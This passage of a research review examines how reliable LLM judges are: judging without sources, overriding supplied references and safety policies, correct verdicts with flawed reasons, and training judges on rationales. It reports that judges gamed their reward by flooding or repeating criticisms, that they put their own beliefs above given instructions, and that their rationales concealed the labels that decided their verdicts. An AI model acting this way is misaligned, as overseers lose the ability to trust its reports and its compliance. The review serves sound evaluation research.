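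The broader test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but did barely better without the document. In this test, showing the judge the document helped far more than paying for a stronger model. Three models can't establish a ceiling for all judges, and a model that happened to know the facts could do better without the document.

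Lacking a source can make a judge reject correct claims as well as accept false ones. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini to find errors in news summaries. The table shows how often it wrongly flagged a correct sentence.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| A human-written reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
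| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, Gemini also flagged 93% of the sentences that did contain errors, but only because it flagged nearly every sentence. The researchers pooled complaints from three runs, which increases false alarms, and used a second model to match each complaint to a sentence. Both choices affect the exact percentages, but they applied to every row of the table, so they can hardly explain a drop from 80% to 31%.

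The last row is surprising because the reference summary was correct, yet adding it to the article more than doubled the false alarms. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries because that was easier than searching the article. Good summaries can include different facts, and a judge working this way would treat a fact as unsupported if the reference summary left it out, even if the article contained it. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.645 with neither.

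Giving the judge the wrong document also increased false alarms. In a test on answers from retrieved passages, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to another item. With the wrong source, it also found 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% with no source. The unrelated document contained no evidence about those errors. The judge found more of them because it flagged more text.

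The most direct evidence of gap-filling comes from a question-answering test in which the judge had to restate the relevant knowledge before giving its verdict. A judge without the source could only reconstruct that knowledge, and it caught 65% of the wrong answers, down from 83% when it gave its verdict without restating anything. This fits the idea that it was checking answers against its own reconstruction. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) says that a judge relying on prior knowledge may also penalise a valid approach because it is unfamiliar. The survey recommends judges that look for missing evidence themselves, for instance by checking whether an agent changed a file.

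Kumar and colleagues also tried to improve the accuracy of judges that had the source. They numbered the source's sentences and required the judges to cite one for every complaint. False alarms fell by about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, which was short of the 25% reduction the researchers had set as their threshold. The share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. The test included only 33 error-free answers, and it introduced the numbering and the citation rule together, so it can't separate their effects. Still, a citation requirement is easy to add and lets a reader check each complaint against the source.

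When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer.

### When a system acts on an uninformed judge's advice

Kumar and colleagues tested how such complaints affect a model's revisions. They gave Gemini's criticisms to the models that had written the responses, then scored the revisions without a judge. The table shows the share of requirements met, or of answers correct, after one revision.

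| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Automatic check of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The largest loss came on instruction following, where the source is the instruction itself. When the models acted on the uninformed judge's reports, they fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that they had already met. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the other 146 while trying to fix something else. In a three-round test on a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after the first round, 71% after the second and 68% after the third.

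A judge that has never seen the instruction is an extreme case. A deployed judge is more likely to see the user's request but not the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by removing the formatting and length requirements from the request they showed the judge. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, whereas it rose by 6 for the same responses when the models were only told to revise.

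The other two columns give less support to the idea that uninformed feedback is worse than none. On question answering, the two results are too close to tell apart. On arithmetic, the bare instruction to revise did the most harm, perhaps because it led the model to abandon correct solutions when it had nothing new to check them against. Gemini's advice on arithmetic was unreliable even when it had the source. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, feedback without the source again lowered all three scores, but feedback with the source raised all three, so the benefit of seeing the source depended on the judge.

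### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge can have all the material it needs and still disregard it. Kumar and colleagues found a hint of this in question answering. Their judge, given no source, flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The question adds no evidence, but it lets the model come up with its own answer and mark against that. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

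To create a conflict between the reference and the judge's beliefs, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type, such as one person's name for another. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers then wrote one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and gave the judge each response twice, once with each reference. The judge's task was to mark a response correct if it agreed with the reference supplied, so a perfect judge would score 100% with either reference.

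They tested 13 judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 13 on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the drops were generally largest.

| Judge | Random swap: original → replaced reference | Plausible swap: original → replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 84.7% → 69.1% |
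| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Half of the responses matched the reference, so random guessing would score 50%. With randomly replaced references, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the responses that matched the reference it was given.

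In one published example, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer had been replaced with "Bing Russell", and the response matched it. The judge marked the response incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan. It had read both texts accurately and described the response truthfully, but its verdict was wrong by the task's standard. Lee and colleagues read 50 rationales from cases where GPT-4o switched from a right verdict to a wrong one after they asked it to reason step by step. In all 50, it overrode the reference with its own knowledge.

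Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could use a false reference as long as it matched their own answer. When the researchers swapped in names of people, famous names lowered accuracy more than obscure ones.

Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on random swaps in SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on random swaps to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

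Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models. Their results support this for larger models, which often did no better than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary version. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge over a supplied answer, and warns that stronger models may be worse in this respect. That warning is based on how GPT-5.2 handled a different task, so Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

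It is also debatable whether a judge should accept a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. A judge that overrides a mistaken reference may give a better mark. But its score then no longer measures agreement with the reference, and the same habit would penalise correct answers when a reference had been updated to reflect new facts. Lee and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring on that last point, because the judges lost little accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts. They lost more on questions about stable facts, presumably because they had firmer beliefs about those.

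Newer judges similarly resist written policies. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label users' requests as safe or unsafe under a policy in the prompt. They then changed the policy, for example to make any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

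The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't touch on what they had learned about safety. Most had no trouble with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but some, including the Claude models, misjudged 15–45% of the harmful requests it required them to pass. When Alloula and colleagues kept the revised policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed every mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts.

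Judges more readily used information about things that were new to them. Alloula and colleagues wrote requests containing slang and events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ended. Short explanations of the new terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm.

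## How often does a correct verdict rest on a poor account of the responses?

Most of the studies described so far start from a wrong verdict and look for its cause. Correct verdicts get less scrutiny, but a judge can also reach one after describing the responses badly. A judge choosing between two responses will be right about half the time even if it has understood neither.

Suppose a judge either understands a pair of responses and chooses correctly, or fails to understand it and guesses. Half of its guesses will be right, so it will have as many lucky verdicts as wrong ones. If 80% of its verdicts are right, 20% are wrong and another 20% are right by luck, which means a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky.

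Lucky guesses are less likely when there are more possible answers. A judge that guessed evenly among four responses would be right once for every three times it was wrong, and a guess at a mathematical problem whose answer could be any number would almost never be right. Wang and colleagues, who proposed rewarding judges for criticisms that resemble those of human reviewers, point out that developers who train models on mathematics already guard against lucky guesses. They discard true/false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do the same with pairwise comparisons, because the task is to choose between two responses.

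### Right verdicts with flawed rationales

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two responses and wrote down their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the key arguments in each judge's rationale with those in the human critique of the same pair. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. Two arguments matched if they made the same point about the same response. The score was again F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of key arguments in both texts. A rationale counted as flawed if it scored 0.5 or less.

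The last column of the table shows how many right verdicts came with a flawed rationale. The column before it uses the judge's accuracy on the same dataset to calculate the share of right verdicts that would be lucky guesses if the judge guessed whenever it lacked a sound reason.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of these expected from guessing | Share of these with a flawed rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
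| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 33.62% |
| RM-R1, a 7B reward model | 65% | 54% | 44.24% |

The measured rates are roughly what guessing would produce, but Claude's is well above that estimate and RM-R1's is below it. A habit such as preferring the longer response could raise a judge's rate, because it can make the judge right more than half the time without a good reason. The rate would also rise if the judge gave good reasons that the human reviewer happened not to mention. RM-R1's rate may be lower because some of its wrong verdicts came from reasoning that misled it rather than from guesses.

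On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found almost no right answers with invalid reasoning. They attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers, and the arithmetic above supports this explanation. But the two tests also used different standards. A solution to a mathematics problem passes if its steps are valid, whereas a rationale passes only if it agrees with one human critique. Two people can prefer the same essay for different sound reasons, so a judge that gave one person's reasons would fail if compared with the other's critique.

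Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales, partly because of the scoring. A judge that prefers the wrong response will mostly praise what the human criticised, and those arguments can't match the human's.

### Asking another model to grade the rationale

Human critiques are expensive, so it would be useful if a second model could evaluate a judge's rationale. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "meta-judge" for a model that assesses other judges' scores and rationales. According to the survey, meta-judges can detect flawed reasoning.

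Wang and colleagues got weaker results. They labelled each judge's rationale by hand as correct or incorrect in 49 cases from HelpSteer3. Three models then graded the same rationales in two ways. In the first, the grader saw the question, both responses and the rationale, and rated the rationale's accuracy. In the second, it compared the rationale's key arguments with the human critique. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the hand labels.

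| Grader | Without the human critique | With the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini agreed with only 13 of the 49 labels when it worked alone, which is worse than tossing a coin. It may have approved nearly every rationale in a sample where most were bad. The wording of the task could have contributed, since the model was asked whether the rationale was accurate, and a trivial complaint can be accurate.

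A grader with the human critique has something close to an answer key. Without the critique, it must work out what is wrong with the two responses, which is the same task the first judge may have failed. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when their judges had to check a claim without its source.

Each of the 49 cases shifts the results by about two percentage points, so the exact figures are unreliable, and all three graders are several generations old. Grading single statements may also be easier than grading whole rationales, as GPT-4's 88% agreement with human labels in Sun and colleagues' study suggests. Still, these results give good reason not to treat one model's approval of another's rationale as confirmation.

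### Counting the reasons that people gave

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by another team at Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues also work, breaks the human reasons into single points before comparing them. GPT-5 turned the comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into checklists of three to seven points. The pairs were split equally among coding, general conversation, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 kept concrete complaints, merged repeated ones, and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 1 is better". The researchers read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the original comments.

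Each judge then listed its reasons in order of importance and gave its verdict. A Qwen3 model matched these reasons to the human points and scored each point from 0 to 1. A point scored 0 if the judge missed it, contradicted it or made it only vaguely, and 1 if the judge made it in full.

A judge's reason could match only one human point. Otherwise a sweeping complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" might earn credit for several specific ones. For each pair of responses, let h be the number of human points and S the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows. Rationale consistency is the average of S/h over all N pairs:

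RC = (S₁/h₁ + … + S_N/h_N) / N.

The researchers tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave the right verdict about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy, but Flash had much lower consistency. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave almost the same scores when used as the matching model. The ranking of judges also stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing pairs that other people had reviewed (a rank correlation of 0.85).

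It is harder to say how bad a score of 0.4 is. A checklist can pool the comments of three reviewers, and one reviewer working alone might not have named every point on it. Each judge in the tests also had to give a fixed number of reasons, such as five, which can't cover a checklist of seven.

The paper calls a judge "deceptively aligned" when its verdicts are right but its reasons are wrong. In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. The evidence here shows only that a judge can give poor reasons for a correct verdict, which doesn't require pretence.

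### The advertising example

The paper illustrates the gap between o3 and o3-mini with a request for advertisements. The user wanted ads for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit 100". Human reviewers preferred response B, and their comments produced four points:

- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads.
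- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models also chose B. o3 made three of the four points, missing only the hashtags, so it scored 75%. o3-mini made none and scored zero. It cited B's emoji and its label for each option. On length, it noted that B presented its ads as "Under 100 Characters", whereas A didn't mention a character count.

So o3-mini relied on B's own label instead of counting the characters. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, the longest at 120, and all of B's ads are within the limit, so B's label and o3-mini's remark about it were both true. But o3-mini could have written the same sentence if B had put that label on ads of 150 characters. That would have been close to the search-filter case, in which a judge repeated an agent's false claim of success.

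Even the human points are open to question. The user didn't say what the limit of 100 applied to. A's four ads total about 65 words, so A would have met a limit of 100 words. A judge that read the request that way would have lost credit even though its interpretation was reasonable.

### What a low score means

o3-mini's zero shows why these scores can't be read as rates of misreporting. It missed everything that the reviewers cared about, but it said nothing plainly false about either response.

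*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* includes two other, starker cases. In both, a judge that the researchers had trained only to give the right verdict scored zero.

The first case concerned a list of moves for a video-game character named Valencia. The judge correctly pointed out that response B misspelled her name as "Valcia". This is a real fault, but the judge got no credit for finding it because it wasn't on the human checklist. The faults on the checklist were that B got the name of the setting wrong, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section.

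In the second case, a user asked how to stop a Python tool from adding certain lines to a program. The judge praised response A for using a real command-line option, but the human reviewers said the option was wrong or didn't exist. The judge's statement was false, yet it received the same score of zero as the true remark about spelling. It still isn't a misreport, because disproving it takes knowledge of the tool.

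GPT-5 can also leave out reviewers' points when it builds the checklist. One user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. A human reviewer noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the remark as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, one of its reasons was that a response had turned to Geoffrey Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. That reason matched nothing on the checklist, although a reviewer had noticed the same mistake about the name. GPT-5 still scored 100%, because three of its other reasons covered the three remaining points.

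The F1 score that Wang and colleagues use also drops when a judge gives extra reasons. If the human critique names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error is counted from the human critique. A judge that names the same error and two other key arguments then scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, just low enough for its rationale to count as flawed, even if all three arguments are true. With only one extra argument, the rationale would score 0.67 and pass.

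"Flawed" also includes trivial complaints. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two messages to a friend who has lost a job and objects that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre. That objection is a matter of taste, not a false statement about the message. The case is also a strange example of a right verdict for the wrong reasons, because the human critique finds fault with the message that the judge preferred.

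The 26–44% figure is therefore the share of right verdicts with flawed rationales, not the rate of misreports. That rate could be higher, since a rationale that shares the human's main arguments can still contain a false statement. Sun and colleagues' count of true and false claims comes closer to measuring it. The planted errors in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* give a clearer target, but its rationale score ignores other genuine errors.

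*EnGRICH* takes a useful step towards separating the cases. During training, a checking model goes through a list of key points and decides whether the judge's rationale gets each one right, omits it or misstates it. With m points right, u omitted or incomplete, and e misstated, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A judge that gets two of four points right and omits the others scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates the other two, it scores 4/8, or 0.5. The difference is modest, but the separate labels show whether the judge omitted a point or got it wrong. The labels cover only the points on the list, so they miss false remarks about anything else. The list may also be incomplete, because a model generates it.

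### Training judges on their reasons

Both Alibaba teams reward the judge for a right verdict, and reward it for good reasons only if the verdict is also right. They reward reasons to avoid reinforcing poor ones that reached the right verdict by luck.

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for a right verdict:

- A wrong verdict earns 0.
- A right verdict with a flawed rationale earns 1.
- A right verdict with a sound rationale earns 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1.

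Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted whether the rationale deserved the bonus. This model kept learning throughout training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing style changed.

They compared a 7B judge trained this way with one trained on verdicts alone. Over seven benchmarks, the first had an average accuracy of 63.4% and the second 61.6%. (The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) They then used each judge as a reward model to train another language model. On a set of difficult prompts, the model trained with the reason-based judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

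Other LLM judges decided those comparisons and may share some of the same weaknesses. Programming problems offer a more independent check, because automatic tests can show whether a solution works. A model that solved 77% of such problems by itself solved 86% when the reason-based judge picked the best of eight attempts, and 75% when the verdict-only judge did the picking.

The bonus also led to new kinds of reward hacking. When the researchers rewarded a judge for covering as many human arguments as possible, it learned to produce a huge number of criticisms. Using the F1 score stopped that, but in long training runs the judge started to repeat the same criticism. The researchers then told the grading model to give repetitive rationales a zero.

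*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the two parts of the reward instead of adding them:

reward = rationale score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 or 0, so a correct verdict gets no credit if none of its reasons match a human point. The rationale score also depends on the order of the reasons. For each reason that matches a human point, the researchers calculate the share of matches among the judge's reasons up to and including that one. They add up these shares and divide the total by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and three of the judge's five reasons match. If the first three match, the score is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the last three match, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. A judge therefore does best by putting its most important reasons first.

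The table compares this training with training on verdicts alone. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are both sets of response pairs with known right verdicts.

| Judge and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

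When each of the two 30B judges was used to train another model, the reason-based judge again gave better results. The model trained with it scored 69% on creative writing and 21% on other hard prompts, compared with 62% and 19% for the model trained with the other judge.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25% before training to 21% on HelpSteer3, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. When the reward included reasons, consistency instead rose to 37% on HelpSteer3 but only to 25% on creative writing, so the improvement barely carried over to a kind of text the judge hadn't trained on. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. With reasons in the reward, that share fell to almost zero.

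Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own rationale. The researchers therefore kept both parts of the reward.

In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in a small Qwen3 judge. They counted how often a correct verdict lacked the evidence in a reference explanation.

| Stage of training | Right verdicts | Share of these without the reference evidence |
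|---|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts only | 75.1% | 22.5% |
| Or rewarded for verdicts and evidence | 77.7% | 4.6% |

With verdict-only rewards, accuracy rose slightly while the share of unsupported correct verdicts doubled, which someone tracking only accuracy would have missed. The 4.6% figure deserves more caution because Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference explanations and another Qwen model wrote the examples that the judge learned from. Some of the gain may come from the judge learning to choose the kinds of evidence that Qwen models mention.

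The strongest reason to doubt the gains in accuracy comes from a retest in *EnGRICH*, which trained two smaller judges with both Alibaba methods and with its own. The table shows their average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| Method of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.86% | 66.60% |
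| Method of *EnGRICH* | 69.22% | 70.32% |

Neither earlier method clearly beat training on verdicts alone. The second was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. The researchers were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make the others perform well. Even so, the retest suggests that the earlier gains depend on the model, the data or the training details.

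The effect on the reasons themselves looks more dependable. Removing the reward for good reasons from the *EnGRICH* method raised the share of correct verdicts with an unreliable rationale from 17% to 26% on the Gemma judge, using Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Average accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

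## Does a judge's explanation show what decided its verdict?

A rationale can agree with a human's reasons and still leave out what decided the verdict. GPT-4's rationale did this for the two answers about business etiquette in Japan, and only reversing their order revealed the omission. Researchers can't observe the cause of a verdict directly, so they run similar experiments in which they keep the responses fixed, change a cue that should make no difference, such as a label naming the author, and compare the verdicts. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, any change in the verdict must come from the cue, and a faithful rationale should mention that cue.

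This test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a judge unaffected by one cue may be influenced by another that its explanation doesn't mention. It also covers only the cues that somebody thought to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reduces this second problem by having a language model propose possible influences and testing each one automatically. In decision tasks such as hiring, it found unmentioned influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, including Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing.

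### New answers and old answers

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to briefly explain each choice. The researchers added two invented labels after each pair, then swapped the labels. Some labels gave dates, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a sentence that dated Response 2 to 1950. Others attributed a response to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source.

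The effect of a pair of labels is

S = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is how often the judge chooses the first response when it has the more favourable label, and p₂ is how often it does so after the swap. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was "new" and 42% of the time when it was "old", so S was 30 percentage points.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
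|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

None of the rationales mentioned a label. They credited the winner with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

S is a net figure because a few verdicts may move against the label, so at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on the factual answers must have changed when the dates did. None of the rationales included the reason. The smallest effects in the table are three or four pairs, too few to mean much.

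The labels can be relevant. An answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a reader who can't check an answer may sensibly trust an expert. That could justify the verdict, but the judges should still have mentioned the label. They had room for only a brief reason, but even a brief reason should include what decided the verdict.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested more judges, six in all, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges rarely or never mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku favoured "new" stories by 71 points but never mentioned their date. Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B often mentioned labels when they compared factual answers, but much less often when they compared stories. The table shows four of the tests on Qwen3-235B, with the size of the shift in percentage points.

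| Labels | Answers: shift | Answers: rationales naming the label | Stories: shift | Stories: rationales naming the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Human or language model | 7 | 2% | 25 | 0% |
| Older or younger author | 17 | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| Black or white author | 3 | 46% | 5 | 4% |

The date affected Qwen's verdicts about equally in both tasks, but its rationales mentioned the date far more often in one than in the other. Ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts on factual answers, yet almost half of the rationales mentioned it. A rationale might mention a label only to dismiss it. So checking whether a rationale mentions a label isn't enough to establish whether the label influenced the verdict.

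Rationales sometimes reveal a bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, and that their rationales mentioned the citations. Rationales may be more likely to mention an influence that sounds like a good reason, as citations do, but these studies didn't test this.

### Hiding, swapping and revealing labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also measured whether the explanation changed when the verdict didn't. They used five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges, and the only task was to compare two summaries of a document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people each checked 100 pairs and rated 94 and 92 of them as ties.

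The labels presented summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of an older kind of program. Each judge saw 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

- **Hidden:** there are no labels.
- **True:** the labels appear as just described. (For the paraphrases, "true" is only a name, since a language model wrote both.)
- **Swapped:** the two labels change places.
- **Uninformative:** the summaries carry credible-looking badges that say nothing about quality.
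- **Revealed later:** the judge decides with swapped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

The main measure for verdicts, label anchoring, is the share of net changes between the hidden condition and a labelled one that went towards the summary the label favours. A score of 1 means that all the changes followed the label, but it doesn't show how many there were. In one test Qwen2.5 scored 0.77 because 10 verdicts in 1,000 moved with the label and 3 moved against it.

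The raw counts are easier to interpret. With an ordinary prompt, the judges chose summary 1 this often:

| Judge | Hidden | True | Swapped | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Labels clearly affected the verdicts, but their content mattered less than one might expect. The judges kept choosing summary 1 after the labels were swapped, although a simple preference for work attributed to a language model should have sent them to summary 2. By the measure used in *The Silent Judge*, the swap moved Gemma by 20 points, Llama by 10 and the other three not at all. It is unclear why almost any label should favour summary 1, especially as the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries.

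The judges changed their verdicts most of the time when they were later given the true labels. The table shows how often they did so.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Tapwal and colleagues attribute these reversals to the labels, but the labels can't fully explain them. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time, whether the labels were true or swapped, so the labels alone would not have made them switch. Asking them to decide again may have been enough. A control group that decided twice without new labels would have helped separate the two effects.

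The evidence about explanations is weaker. For pairs on which the verdict stayed the same, the researchers turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the explanations written with and without labels:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The distance between two explanations ranges from 0, for identical explanations, to 1. Rewording an explanation without changing its reasons also increases the distance, so a large distance doesn't show that the reasons changed. The reported values, 0.75 to 0.81, are also hard to believe, because they would require a cosine similarity of about −0.5 or lower, which would be strange for two explanations of the same comparison. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported values may be that share instead.

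A second measure compares each explanation's embedding with descriptions of the favoured label and the other label. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, where 1 would mean that every explanation was closer to the favoured label's description. But explanations unrelated to either label might score around 0.5 by chance, so 0.43 is poor evidence that the labels shaped Mistral's explanations.

### Writing down the evidence first

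The last column of that table comes from Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure meant to stop a judge from choosing first and then looking for reasons.

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes become final, and the judge can't edit them or add evidence.
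3. Using only the notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The scores are added up with equal weights, and the totals decide the verdict. The judge then writes a one-sentence justification that must refer to the notes.

Judges given the same four criteria but no fixed notes (middle column) changed their verdicts about as often as judges with the ordinary prompt, so naming the criteria isn't enough to prevent these changes. With those criteria and no labels, Mistral chose summary 1 for 206 of 1,000 cases and called most of them ties. With true labels, it chose summary 1 for 920.

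The evidence-first judges were much steadier, partly because they seldom picked a winner and so had few verdicts to reverse. Without labels, they called a tie in 82–94% of cases, while judges with the ordinary prompt never did, although their instructions allowed it. This is a real improvement, since a tie was usually the right answer for these paraphrases. Summaries with a small but real difference in quality would be a more useful test. The paper also compares language-model summaries with those of older programs, and the judges nearly always preferred the language-model summaries, but the paper doesn't give separate results for each prompt.

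The judge can also see the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could influence which passages it quotes. Locking the notes would then preserve that influence. Where the software controls what the judge sees, it would be a simple improvement to hide the labels until the notes are final.

The results suggest that evidence-first judging is worth trying, but they don't prove that it makes explanations faithful. They have no confidence intervals, and none of the five judges is close to the current frontier.

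### Judges that reason or use tools

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it has more room to mention what influenced it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for such mentions in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one of three judges that labelled responses safe or unsafe. In some runs, the prompt included a warning that the model under assessment would be retrained or shut down if it scored low, or a promise that it would be released more widely if it scored high.

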